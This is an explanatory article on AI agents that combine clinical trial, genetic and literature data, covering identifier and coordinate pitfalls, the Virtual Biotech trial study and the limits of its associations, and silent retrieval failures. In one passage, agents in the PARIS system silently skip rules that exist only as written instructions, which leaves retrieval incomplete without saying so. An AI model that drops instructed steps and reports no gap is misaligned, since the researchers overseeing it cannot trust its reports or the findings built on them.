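# AI agents that combine clinical trial, genetic and literature data: validation and human oversight

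## Research agents, trial records and genetic databases

A biomedical research agent is a computer program that takes a question about disease, searches databases and papers, runs calculations on what it retrieves and writes an answer. It is built around a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word (Pinchevsky Itan and Itan, 2026, *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health*). Scientists use these agents to look for findings, meaning patterns in data that might point to a new drug, a better trial or a different treatment. The data come mostly from public clinical trial records, databases of human genetic variation and published papers.

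A hypothetical question shows what each of these can contribute: does a drug that inhibits the protein encoded by gene X help in disease Y? That protein is the drug's target. Disease Y is common, runs in families and often puts people in hospital.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question in one turn, using patterns the model learned in training. The answer may be correct, or it may rely on a paper that does not exist, and both kinds of answer read alike. A language model with tools can query a database or use a calculator before it answers. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reserves the word "agent" for a system that also pursues a goal through several rounds of action and revises its plan after each result.

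For gene X, the model might first write a plan to find the database identifiers of X and Y, collect the genetic evidence that connects them, and then look for drugs against X and trials of those drugs. Next it writes a tool call, a short structured line of text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The model usually cannot run anything itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, reads the line, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. Based on the result, the model makes another tool call, changes the plan, or stops and writes its report.

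The tools can be quite ordinary. Open Targets (2026), a partnership of academic and industrial groups that maintains a database of possible drug targets, released an official connection for agents in January 2026. It includes a tool that searches for a gene or disease by name and another that queries the database. An agent would use the first to turn "gene X" into an identifier and the second to fetch the evidence that links the gene to disease Y. If no drug against X turned up, the agent could search the trial registry for the disease instead. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* that a search engine cannot refine a query by reasoning about the results.

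The second step can also pass on mistakes from the first. Gene names overlap, and if the first search returns the wrong identifier, every later step will run normally but on the wrong gene. Ahn makes the general point that an agent that acts without waiting for a person can carry an error through a longer workflow. Pinchevsky Itan and Itan note that retrieval reduces unsupported statements but still leaves errors where the retrieved material is incomplete or out of date, or where the model summarises it wrongly. Errors also depend on how the model is connected to the database. When Open Targets tried 140 questions on various set-ups, generic connections to its database had higher error rates than the team thought acceptable for choosing targets, though the announcement gives neither the rates nor the models used.

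In larger systems of AI agents, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a question among specialist agents and combines their answers. But Yanjun Gao, who works on medical AI at the University of Colorado Anschutz, told DeBonis (2026), in *AI Agents in Science*, that asking a single chatbot a few questions is often enough. She also traced agents back almost two decades, to telephone booking systems that identified the date and destination in a caller's sentence.

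### Genetic records

Suppose geneticists compare 10,000 people who carry a variant near gene X with 10,000 who do not. (A variant is a position where people's DNA differs, or one of the forms found there.) Disease Y affects 800 of the carriers and 1,000 of the non-carriers. The variant and the disease are associated because they occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. The carriers' relative risk, which is their risk divided by the non-carriers' risk, is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.8.

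The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the variant and the disease were unrelated. Here it is about 0.0000008. With only 100 people in each group and the same percentages, it would be about 0.6, although the relative risk would still be 0.8. A p-value therefore depends heavily on how many people took part and is a poor guide to the size of an effect. It is also not the probability that the finding is wrong.

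A tiny p-value can also come from confounding, which occurs when a third factor is linked to both things being compared. Suppose the variant has no effect on Y. In the north of a country, 80% of people carry it and everyone's risk of Y is 5%. In the south, 20% carry it and everyone's risk is 15%, perhaps because of diet. If a study pools 1,000 people from each region, 7% of carriers will have Y, compared with 13% of non-carriers. Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues (2024), in *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*, warn that subgroups within a population can produce such associations, which reflect who entered the sample rather than the biology of the trait.

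Whether inhibiting gene X helps in disease Y is a causal question. Inhibiting X helps if changing X changes what happens to patients, for example if two of every 100 people who take the inhibitor avoid a hospital admission they would otherwise have had. An association is compatible with such an effect but does not establish it.

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, makes the carrier comparison for a very large number of variants at once. The GWAS Catalog collects the results of human studies that test more than 100,000 variants, and on 1 July 2024 it held 625,113 associations from 6,921 publications. Its standard file format requires eight fields for each variant:

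- the chromosome and the position on it
- the two alleles, that is, the alternative forms of the DNA at that position
- the effect size and its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is
- the frequency of the allele in question, and the p-value

For a disease, the effect size is usually an odds ratio. In the invented study, the odds of having Y are 800 to 9,200 for carriers and 1,000 to 9,000 for non-carriers, which gives an odds ratio of 0.78. For a measured trait such as blood pressure, the effect size is a "beta", the change in the trait associated with each copy of the allele. Curators list associations with p-values below 0.00001. This threshold is much stricter than the usual 0.05 because a search across so many variants produces small p-values by chance. The variant near X would be listed, but most geneticists would want a p-value below 0.00000005 before treating the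 association as established.

At this point, the agent has only a location in the genome. The variant is near X but may act through another gene. The entry also does not show whether the protective form lowers or raises the activity of X, and if it raises activity, an inhibitor would do harm. Finally, the study compared people who have Y with people who do not, so its result bears on who develops Y, whereas the drug would be for people who already have it.

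ClinVar is an archive of genetic variants at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). According to NCBI's *What is ClinVar?*, each entry gives a variant, a condition, a classification of the variant for that condition, the submitter's name and any evidence the submitter supplied. For inherited disease, the main classifications run from "benign" through "uncertain significance" to "pathogenic". If a laboratory had submitted a variant that completely disables X and classified it as pathogenic for a severe childhood disorder, that would be a reason to worry about the safety of an X inhibitor, but it would not show whether the inhibitor helps in Y.

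The archive leaves out GWAS data and variants that were observed in a patient but not classified. Its staff do not judge the submissions, but they mark how well supported each one is. According to NCBI's *review status*, a practice guideline gets four gold stars, an expert panel gets three, laboratories that agree with one another get two, and laboratories that conflict get one.

Variant classifications are often uncertain, even for well-studied genes. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype*, a review of inherited high cholesterol, counted 10,810 ClinVar variants in three cholesterol genes as of December 2025. Of these, 3,669 were of uncertain significance and 1,236 had conflicting classifications, together 45% of the total. In one of the genes, *APOB*, submitters had wrongly attached more than 60% of the variants to both high-cholesterol and low-cholesterol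 conditions. An agent that relied on those labels without checking them could get the direction of a variant's effect backwards, which would be a serious error when evaluating an inhibitor.

Open Targets works at the level of the gene. One entry is a pair, a target and a disease, with all the evidence that connects them and a score between 0 and 1. Open Targets' *Target–disease associations* gives the arithmetic. Within one data source, the software sorts the pieces of evidence by strength, divides the first by 1, the second by 4, the third by 9 and so on, adds the results, and divides the sum by 1.644, the most that any list could reach. Three pieces with strengths 1, 0.9 and 0.8 yield

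(1 + 0.9/4 + 0.8/9) / 1.644 ≈ 0.80

The strongest piece alone would have given 0.61. A similar sum then combines the data sources, with some, such as text mining of papers, at a fifth of full weight.

The score therefore rises with the amount of research on a disease as well as with the strength of the evidence. *Open Targets Platform*, the consortium's paper on the database, describes the ranked list as a summary of confidence in a causal relationship, but the documentation warns users not to read the score as a measure of confidence. The documentation is the safer guide, since the best target in a neglected disease may have a low score simply because little research has been done.

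Some of the links are also indirect. Open Targets infers a link between a protein and a disease when a drug that acts on the protein has reached trials for the disease. The entry shows the highest stage of development the drug has reached, not whether it worked, so a drug that failed in a large final trial is still listed at that stage.

### Trial records

A randomised trial deals with confounding directly by assigning patients to the X inhibitor or a placebo by chance. The two groups therefore contain roughly the same proportions of northerners and southerners, and of carriers and non-carriers. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the most likely cause.

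Trials often report that difference as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur. A hazard ratio of 0.75 for hospital admission means that at any given time, among patients not yet admitted, those on the drug are admitted at three quarters of the rate of those on placebo. If half the placebo group has been admitted by the end of the trial, about 41% of the drug group has, and the relative risk is 0.81. If the trial continues until 90% of the placebo group has been admitted, the relative risk rises to 0.91, while the hazard ratio stays at 0.75 if the drug's effect is steady. An agent that records one measure as the other makes a silent error, which produces a plausible but wrong result and no error message.

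ClinicalTrials.gov is the main public registry of such trials in the United States. NIH's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026) lists what an entry contains at registration: who can take part, the interventions, the design, the key dates, and the primary and secondary outcome measures (the primary outcome is the main thing the trial is designed to test). Results are added later in tables that, according to the registry's guide, *About the Results Database*, show how many participants started, finished and dropped out; their characteristics at the start; the outcomes in each group; and the adverse events.

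These tables contain no data on individual patients, so an agent cannot work out whether carriers of the variant near X did better unless the sponsor broke down the results by genotype. The tables also contain no discussion, so a failed trial is listed without possible explanations, such as too low a dose or disease that was too advanced. Registry staff review submissions for clarity but cannot confirm their scientific accuracy.

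Trial records often have no results tables at all. In an internal analysis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of the studies that probably had to post results had not done so, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, according to Gottfried (2026) in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results*. The gaps are unlikely to be random. The FDA says sponsors often fail to report unfavourable results, which makes drug development look more successful than it is. In 2022, for instance, the agency had to warn the company Ocugen before it submitted the results of a late-stage trial of an eye drug that had missed its primary endpoints.

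Still, an agent should not treat missing results as evidence that a trial failed. The trial may be unfinished, its reporting deadline (generally a year after the last participant's main measurement) may not have passed, or the reporting law may not apply to it. Phase 1 trials, usually the first in humans, are exempt, so the registry might well show nothing if a company had dropped an early X inhibitor because it was toxic.

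### Papers

In a paper, researchers explain why they tried something, how they did it and what they think it means, none of which is in the tables. A paper on gene X might include experiments in mice without the gene or in cells in a dish, or an argument for why the inhibitor should work only early in the disease. Interpretation can also become advocacy in a paper, so an agent has to separate what the researchers measured from what they concluded.

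The narrative form of publication discards failed experiments and rejected hypotheses, according to a preprint Ahn cites. If ten laboratories tested the same hypothesis and only the two with encouraging results published them, even a flawless summary of the literature would be misleading. Papers and registry entries also do not always cover the same trials. TechTarget describes a mid-stage cancer trial by Acceleron Pharma whose results were published behind a paywall in 2019 but were missing from the registry until the FDA threatened a penalty in 2021.

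If a GWAS points towards X as a target but a trial of an X inhibitor has failed, the target may be wrong, the drug may have been too weak, or the trial may have enrolled patients in whom the damage was already done. The genetic data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations because they involve no drug, and the trial record covers only one drug at one dose in one group of people. A paper on how much of the drug reached the tissue might settle the question, if one exists. Agents that read across all the sources are useful because explaining a failed trial may require evidence from more than one of them.

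Cerezo and colleagues note that the GWAS Catalog feeds other databases, including an Open Targets genetics resource. If an agent finds the same genetic association in a paper, the Catalog and Open Targets, the three results may come from a single study and so not be independent evidence.

### Three uses of a finding

Ahn suggests reading the evidence on clinical agents by its distance from an action that affects a patient. The same yardstick works for findings.

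The choice of what to study is the step furthest from the patient. A laboratory that picks a target because of a false finding loses months and money, but nobody has taken a drug yet, and the laboratory's own experiments will probably expose the mistake. Passing over a good target causes little immediate loss, but the mistake may never come to light because nobody runs the experiment that would reveal it.

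Trial designers use the finding to help decide who can enrol, what dose they receive and which outcome counts. A mistake here can expose hundreds of people to side effects with no prospect of benefit. It can also halt the development of a drug that works. If an agent wrongly reports that only carriers of the variant respond, the trial recruits the wrong patients and fails, and the whole programme may end as a result. No one can count on a second trial to correct the mistake. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval in the United States was one.

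When a doctor uses the finding to treat someone, there is no later stage to catch the error before it does harm, and the patient may give up a treatment that works for one that does not. The finding also describes a group rather than the individual patient. NCBI's *Representation of classifications in ClinVar* makes the same distinction, since ClinVar records classify a variant and do not interpret a patient's case. Even a true relative risk of 0.8 does not settle whether to prescribe the X inhibitor. The drug would prevent two admissions per 100 people whose risk of admission is 10%, but only two per 1,000 people whose risk is 1%, and side effects might be equally frequent in both groups.

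## From a question to a finding: how a multi-agent system works

The Virtual Biotech is a research system from Stanford University in which AI agents divide up a question about a drug or a disease, much as the departments of a drug company would. According to Stanford Medicine (2026), its senior developer, the data scientist James Zou, has built several systems of this kind. Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) presented the system in a February preprint, *The Virtual Biotech*, and the journal *Science* published the study on 17 September. The system's best-known finding, from a dataset of 55,984 clinical trials, is that drugs did better when their targets were active mainly in particular types of cell.

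### From the question to the report

A user types a question in ordinary language. An example on the website for Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* asks what evidence supports the protein B7-H3 as a target in lung cancer. The orchestrator, which the developers named the Chief Scientific Officer, first agrees on the scope with the user. If a user asks whether an inhibitor of gene X helps in disease Y, "helps" could mean preventing the disease or keeping people who already have it out of hospital. If the orchestrator picks the wrong meaning, every specialist agent will address the wrong question, even if its work is sound. A person reading the plan could catch the mistake in a minute.

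The orchestrator then breaks the question into parts and gives them to specialist agents, each with its own tools and databases. Zhang and colleagues list the fields as statistical genetics, functional genomics (what genes do and how cells control them), pathways and interactions, chemoinformatics (computer analysis of drug molecules), disease biology and clinical data. For gene X, the genetics agent might find the protective variant. A functional genomics agent could then check whether the variant lowers X's activity, while a clinical agent searches for trials of existing X inhibitors.

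Because each specialist agent handles one kind of material, it has fewer tools to choose between and less text to process. The weak point is the handover, when the specialist summarises its findings for the orchestrator. Suppose the genetics agent retrieves an association with a p-value of 0.000002, which falls short of the usual threshold for an established result, and summarises it as "genetic support for X". Without the p-value, the orchestrator will give this doubtful association the same weight as a solid one.

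A reviewer agent then evaluates the methods and claims. According to Stanford, it guides further analysis when the evidence is incomplete, so agents can repeat steps before the orchestrator writes the final report. With gene X, the reviewer might object that the draft uses genetic data about who develops Y to recommend a drug for people who already have it. The orchestrator could then ask for genetic studies of how the disease progresses or narrow the claim. Plausible errors are much harder for a reviewer to catch. If the clinical agent has recorded a failed trial as a success, nothing in the draft will look odd, and the reviewer would have to check the trial record to find the mistake.

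The website also describes the evidence as traceable, so that users can examine what supports each conclusion. This requires a provenance record, a log linking each claim to the source, database version, query and code that produced it. A user who doubted the sentence about genetic support could then trace it to the p-value behind it.

The Spanish press report *Una empresa de biotecnología sin laboratorios ni empleados humanos* (Infosalus) quotes Zou asking whether a fully independent company of agents could handle drug discovery. The system is far from fully independent. A person still chooses the problem, judges the results and decides what to test in the physical world, as the Polish article *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (Spider's Web, 2026) points out.

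### One agent per trial

For the trial study, the researchers had the agents look for properties that distinguish the targets of successful drugs from those of unsuccessful ones. This first required knowing how each trial ended, but the registry often has no results. The system therefore assigned a separate agent to each of 37,075 phase 2 and phase 3 trials to find out. Phase 2 trials look for early signs that a drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in larger groups.

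In Spider's Web, each agent began with ClinicalTrials.gov. If the outcome was missing there, the agent looked for a published paper and then, if needed, other sources. For trials in general, these can include company announcements and regulators' documents. The agent then had to interpret the trial's design, decide whether the trial had met its goal (the trial's outcome label), collect the adverse events and enter everything in a standard format.

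If the registry has no results for a trial of an X inhibitor, the agent might find a paper that reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 for hospital admission and label the trial as having met its primary endpoint. Without a paper, it might have only the company's press release. Sponsors often leave unfavourable results unreported, so labels based on announcements are probably biased towards success. Wrong labels can weaken a real association between targets and outcomes, or create a false one if errors are more common for some kinds of target than for others.

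The agents finished in about six hours. Spider's Web reports that a single agent would have needed about 1,839 hours, or more than 76 days. That works out to three minutes per trial and an average of about 300 agents running at any moment. The "37,000 employees" in the headlines were therefore short jobs, most of which had finished before others began. Infosalus reports that about 50,000 trials took less than a week, a longer time that may include later steps of the study. Zou says people would have needed years. No human team could reread every trial at the agents' speed, so anyone checking the labels has to draw a sample.

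The September press accounts give the same percentages as the February preprint, so the main analysis was probably complete by February. If so, the trial agents ran on a language model that was at least seven months old when *Science* published the article. A newer model might label the same trials more accurately, but the published associations depend on the older model's labels.

Some results may depend less on those labels than others. A list of a drug's trials is enough to show whether the drug moved from phase 1 to phase 2, without knowing how any of them ended. But to count adverse events, an agent has to find and read the right table.

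### Two scores for each target

The agents compared the trial outcomes with two properties of the target, both calculated from single-cell RNA sequencing. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, and this technique counts the copies in each cell separately. Older methods grind up a piece of tissue and measure the average, so a gene that is very active in a few cells can look the same as one that is slightly active everywhere.

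The first property is cell-type specificity, the extent to which one type of cell accounts for a gene's activity. Dann, Teeple and colleagues, in *Estimating the impact of single-cell RNA sequencing of human tissues*, give the example of the GLP-1 receptor, the target of several common diabetes drugs, which is normally active in the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas. There are several ways to turn specificity into a number. One widely used index, tau, compares the gene's average activity in each cell type with its highest average. If gene X has averages of 10, 1, 1 and 0 in four cell types, then

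tau = [(1 − 10/10) + (1 − 1/10) + (1 − 1/10) + (1 − 0/10)] / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.93

Tau ranges from 0 for a gene that is equally active in every type to 1 for a gene active in only one type. A gene with averages of 10, 9, 8 and 9 would have a tau of 0.13.

Such a score depends on how the data divide cells into types. Suppose a gene is equally active in all T cells, a kind of immune cell, and inactive in three other cell types. Its tau is 1. If the curators had split the T cells into five subtypes, its tau would be 0.43, even though its biology was the same. Dann and colleagues point out that contributors to single-cell databases sometimes give identical cells different labels, or different cells the same label. An agent that calculates specificity without checking the labels can therefore make an undetected error.

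The second property, bimodality, describes whether a gene behaves like a light switch or a dimmer, a comparison reported by Infosalus. Two genes could each have an average activity of 5 across 100 cells. The switch-like gene might be at 0 in 50 cells and at 10 in the other 50, while the dimmer-like gene would be near 5 in nearly all of them. However, single-cell sequencing misses many RNA copies, so a gene with steady but low activity can seem off in cells where it is on.

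According to the preprint's abstract, the agents derived the cell-type features from single-cell atlases, which are reference collections of cells from many people. Infosalus reports that the molecular data came from the trials themselves, but the abstract is the more reliable source. A specificity score based on an atlas describes the gene, not the patients who took the drug, so it cannot show, for example, whether patients whose cells made a lot of protein X responded better to the inhibitor.

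Trials of drugs with the same target can share a specificity score. If 200 trials tested drugs against one protein, they would provide 200 outcomes but perhaps only one value for specificity. The number of different targets therefore limits the strength of the evidence far more than the number of trials does. An analysis that treated the 200 trials as independent would produce a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) that is too narrow.

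### The three associations

Zhang and colleagues report that drugs targeting cell-type-specific genes were 40% more likely to progress from phase 1 to phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market, and that they had 32% lower rates of adverse events. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans* applies the same figures to targets that are both cell-type-specific and switch-like, compared with "broader targets". Infosalus applies them to genes that work like a switch. The abstract and the website's description of the study link the three figures only to specificity. A company should check which comparison produced the 40% figure before using it to choose a switch-like target.

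The abstract gives no baseline rates, confidence intervals or adjustments, and each of these could change what the figures mean. If half of all drugs against broad targets pass phase 1, "40% more likely" means that 70% of drugs against specific targets pass when read as a relative risk, but only 58% when read as an odds ratio of 1.4. The difference is smaller for rare outcomes. If 10% of drugs against broad targets reach the market, the figure for specific targets is about 15% as a relative risk and 14% as an odds ratio. Either way, roughly six in seven drugs against specific targets would not reach the market.

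The abstract equates reaching the market with phase 4, the stage of trials that companies and researchers run after a drug's approval. This measure is convenient for an agent working from trial records, but it is imperfect. Some approved drugs never have a phase 4 trial, while popular ones have dozens, so a few heavily studied drugs could dominate the result if the analysis counted trials instead of counting each drug once. A drug that entered phase 1 in 2024 has also had little time to reach phase 4, however good it is.

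The 32% figure is even harder to interpret. A rate of adverse events might be the share of patients who had at least one event or the number of events per patient, and both usually rise with the length of a trial. Patients on placebo also report adverse events, and in a cancer trial many events come from the cancer itself or from other treatments. A fair comparison would need to account for the disease, the length of the trial and the events in the control group. Otherwise, the drugs with specific targets might look safer only because researchers had tested them in shorter trials or healthier people.

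Business Today reports that the patterns appeared across cancer and diseases of the brain, heart, kidney and lung. A single disease area with unusually safe drugs and unusually specific targets is therefore less likely to have produced the whole result.

### How far a retrospective association goes

The website calls the trial study a "retrospective analysis", meaning it examined drugs that companies had already chosen and tested. Drug programmes were not randomly assigned specific or broad targets, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect success.

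The type of drug might explain why drugs with specific targets pass phase 1 more often. Antibodies usually act on proteins on the outside of cells, and some of those proteins occur on only a few cell types. Suppose that 70% of antibodies and 40% of pills pass phase 1, whatever their target. If antibodies make up 80% of the programmes with specific targets and 20% of those with broad ones, the pass rates will be 64% and 46%. Drugs with specific targets are then 39% more likely to pass, even though specificity has no effect. Comparing antibodies with antibodies and pills with pills would reveal this, if the agent recorded the type of drug correctly.

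The outcome of a trial is unlikely to have caused the specificity, because a drug's success does not change which cells in a healthy person use the target gene. Reverse causation is therefore less of a worry here than it often is with retrospective data. However, the choice of score could have depended on the outcomes. If the agents tried many properties of the targets and reported the ones that gave the clearest results, some of the apparent effect would be luck.

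Dann and colleagues had already asked almost the same question. They took 2,663 gene-disease pairs, covering 25 diseases, from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database of drug development, and tested whether each gene was specific to a cell type in the tissue relevant to its paired disease. A gene specific to a cell type in the oesophagus, for example, did not count as specific for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Among the pairs that had entered phase 1, those with a cell-type-specific gene had higher odds of progressing (odds ratio 1.39, p = 0.0078 after correction for multiple testing).

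If the Virtual Biotech's 40% is also an odds ratio, the two results are almost identical. Their agreement is good evidence that the phase 1 association does not depend on how the agents read the trials. It is weaker evidence that specificity causes success, because both studies drew on much the same history of drug development and would share any confounding in it. It also makes the phase 1 result less of a discovery by the agents than press accounts suggest.

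The market figure has much less support. Dann and colleagues found no evidence that specificity made approval more likely, and among the pairs already in development they saw a weak association in the opposite direction. When they extended the analysis to 227 diseases, specificity was again associated with early progress but not with approval, while genetic evidence for the target was associated with approval. Only 145 pairs in the smaller dataset had reached the market, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and they do not regard the result as conclusive.

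The two studies may disagree because they used different records. Dann and colleagues got different results when they replaced Pharmaprojects records with Open Targets records, and the two databases differed most on which targets belonged to approved drugs. The 48% figure therefore most needs a second analysis with another database. The claim that the pattern holds across disease areas also needs checking, because specific targets for lung and colon diseases in the larger dataset were slightly less likely to pass from phase 1 to phase 2, although chance could explain the difference.

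An effect at the start of development has a plausible explanation. Zou suggests that a target that works like a switch in one type of cell may be easier, and therefore safer, to control with a drug. Dann and colleagues had similarly suggested that drugs might be less toxic if their targets are confined to certain cells. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, so both explanations fit the phase 1 result and the lower rate of adverse events. Neither explains why such drugs would work better in patients, and developers generally have to show that a drug works before it is approved.

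A drug's progress through the trial phases is an imperfect measure of whether it works, because companies also abandon drugs over cost, competition or a change of strategy. Dann and colleagues could find a recorded reason for failure for only 13 of the 74 gene–disease pairs that had failed in phase 3.

A laboratory choosing between two otherwise similar targets could reasonably use specificity to decide which to study first. But the association does not show that switching from a broad target to a specific one would raise the laboratory's chance of success by 40%. It also provides little evidence about gene X in particular, since a specific target can still have nothing to do with disease Y. The developers caution that the system's analyses "generate hypotheses that require further testing and validation". Zou told Infosalus that the next step was to take new findings into real laboratories.

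The preprint's two further demonstrations are a proposed drug against B7-H3 and an explanation for a failed trial in ulcerative colitis. These show that a system can produce a finding worth discussing, but they don't give an error rate. To measure that, someone would need to run the system on many questions with known answers and count the failures.

### Three other designs

Biomni, another system from Stanford, relies on one general agent with a large library of tools. Ling (2026), in *Meet Biomni*, reports that it can turn a plain-language request into an entire research workflow, and that its developers call it the first general-purpose biomedical agent able to work alongside human scientists. A single agent doesn't pass results to other agents, so it avoids losses such as a p-value left out of a specialist agent's summary. The ready-made tools also reduce the need to improvise database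 queries or rely on the model's memory. However, the agent has to pick the right tool from a long list, and if it misreads the question at the start, there is no specialist agent to catch the mistake.

Biomni's developers compared it with people on separate tasks and also tried it on research problems, including some in metabolism and precision health. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, it came close to human performance in querying databases, analysing sequences and molecular cloning (copying pieces of DNA). It struggled with nuanced clinical judgement and deep biological synthesis. For gene X, it would therefore be more dependable at retrieving the variant than at deciding whether the variant justifies a trial. This assessment concerns the academic system, which the team spun out as a company, Phylo, in September 2025. A version with a newer language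 model might do better.

In DeepEvidence, the agents build an evidence graph as they search. Each point in the graph is an item such as a gene, variant, drug or disease, and each line is a reported link between two of them. In the invented example, one line would connect the variant to disease Y, another would connect the inhibitor to protein X, and each would need to include its source. If no line connected the variant to the activity of X, a reader could see the gap in the argument, which a fluent paragraph might have hidden. The graph could also prevent double counting, because agents that recognise that several reports describe the same study can attach them to a single line.

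Including a link in a graph does not make it true, however, and a longer chain is more likely to contain a false link. If an argument needs five links and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, there is only a 59% chance that all five are right. A useful test of such a system would therefore check the final answer and also compare the links with their sources.

Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues (2026), at the Warsaw company Ingenix.AI, designed BioResearcher to follow a set procedure. They argue that general-purpose models and ready-made agent systems tend either to answer in one go or to run without a defined end, and that neither approach produces work someone else can audit. BioResearcher first matches the user's question to a playbook, a set of instructions for that type of research. It then assigns the steps to specialist agents with access to more than 30 tools and machine-learning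 models. The system is meant to preserve gene and drug identifiers, the uncertainty of each result and a source readers can retrieve.

Each playbook has a version, which helps users work out why two runs disagree. Suppose the system recommends the X inhibitor in March and rejects it in October. If the playbook changed in between, the new instructions may be responsible. If it stayed the same, the user can look for a change in the databases or the language model, or run the question again to see how much the answer varies by chance. A fixed procedure also makes it harder for an agent to skip a step, such as searching for failed trials. But the system still has to choose the right playbook. If it treated the question about gene X as a request to summarise the literature, it could follow every instruction correctly and never look for a trial with unpublished results.

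## Retrieving genetic records and linking them to drugs and diseases

Before an agent can judge whether inhibiting gene X might help treat disease Y, it has to join records from databases that use different names for the same things. It turns each name into an identifier, queries the databases, reads the results, and connects a variant to a gene, the gene to a protein and the protein to a drug. Most mistakes in these steps trigger no warning. *Addressing challenges in agentic retrieval of structured data from biomedical databases* (2026) starts from the concern that incomplete or irreproducible retrieval can distort how researchers assess variants and infer mechanisms.

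### Names, identifiers and coordinates

A gene has one official symbol and often several aliases. TOP1, Topo-I and topoisomerase I all refer to the same protein, which has one identifier in Ensembl, a gene database, and another in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules. Capital letters can matter too. In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B for the official symbol of "GalNAc-T4". It ignored the capitals and answered GALNT4, but the expected answer was POC1B-GALNT4. Gene databases list these separately, so an agent that picked the wrong one would collect evidence for the wrong entry.

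The same genetic variant can appear under different names. The change that causes sickle cell disease is "Glu6Val" in older papers and "Glu7Val" in current nomenclature, which starts counting one amino acid earlier. An agent that searches for only one of these names will miss papers that use only the other. *Evidence Aggregator* (2025) describes this lack of standard names as an obstacle even for software built to collect variants from the literature. It also notes that free databases such as ClinVar do not systematically gather every published paper on a variant.

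The usual problem in linking records to diseases is that the disease term is too broad. Kong, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Dingent*, describe a query that starts from degenerative myelopathy, a spinal cord disease of dogs. The query finds the associated genes in one database, then looks them up in a second using the broader filter "neurodegenerative disease". The second set of records may therefore concern quite different conditions in other species. Kong and colleagues point this out, but a one-line summary of the results could easily omit it.

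All three can be checked by looking up each identifier again and comparing its official name, species and definition with what the user asked for. If the agent had to use a broader disease term than the user's, it should report both. An ordinary program can do most of this, and a person can settle the ambiguous cases before the search begins.

Genomic coordinates need a separate check because a variant's position number depends on the version, or build, of the reference genome. Two builds are in common use, GRCh37 and the newer GRCh38. One well-known variant in *APOE*, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, is at position 45,411,941 on chromosome 19 in GRCh37 and at 44,908,684 in GRCh38. An agent that looks up the GRCh37 number in GRCh38 will retrieve a position about half a million bases away from the variant, possibly in another gene.

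A program can detect this by comparing the reference letter in each record with the letter at that position in the assumed build. A single match means little because, with only four letters, a wrong position will match about a quarter of the time. Ten matches in a row would occur by chance only about once in a million tries.

### Reading all the results

Many databases return results in pages. If 2,340 records match a query and each page holds 1,000, the agent has to make three requests. If it stops after the first, it gets 1,000 valid records and no error message, but misses the other 1,340.

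Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They ran an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 resources, including ClinVar and ClinicalTrials.gov. They confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 arose in a database's programming interface (API) and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the agent to the API. The agent usually told the user when a service was unavailable, but it often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

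Singh and colleagues wrote the tests to reproduce problems they already suspected, so the 91 cases do not mean that 46% of ordinary queries fail. Most of the missing information never reached the language model, so a better model would not be enough.

Sometimes the agent's own instructions cause the truncation. In *PARIS*, Cruz et al. (2026) built a system of agents for reviewing literature and told one to read every page of results. But a template elsewhere in the system specified "about 200 papers", and the first round of searches stopped at the first page of each query. They also found that agents can silently skip rules that exist only as written instructions. Ordinary code should therefore control how many pages the agent reads.

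That code can compare the number of distinct records retrieved with the total the database reports. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* describes such a check on a search that fetched 49,172 abstracts, and the totals matched. If the totals differ, the agent should fetch the missing records or state how many it left out.

An empty result also needs careful interpretation, because the database may have no record of the variant, the identifier may be wrong, or the input file may be blank. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) describes a computational biologist who gave an empty file to a tool in ClawBio, a library of genetic analyses for agents. The tool reported that everything was normal and recommended doses for 51 drugs. When Corpas and colleagues repeated the test on the current release, it stopped with an error.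 Kong and colleagues used a sensible rule for scoring answers when no record matched. The system had to say that this copy of the database contained no matching record, and it got no credit for concluding that the biological link did not exist.

### Repeating the query

*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a test in which agents retrieved virus sequences from an NCBI database. One request, for Ebola sequences from the 2014 outbreak in West Africa, should have returned 266 records. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, then 15, then 5 from the same prompt. The largest set looked plausible but contained no sequences from Guinea. It moved the estimated origin of the outbreak from January to April 2014, and one of the smaller sets moved it to 1922.

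The full test in the preprint *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Luebbert, 2026) had 120 requests. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, averaging 91.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the least accurate, at 16.9%. Accuracy fell as requests combined more filters. The team then gave the agents gget virus, a fixed retrieval program that applies the filters and collects every page the same way each time. With it, every system reached at least 90.0%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%.

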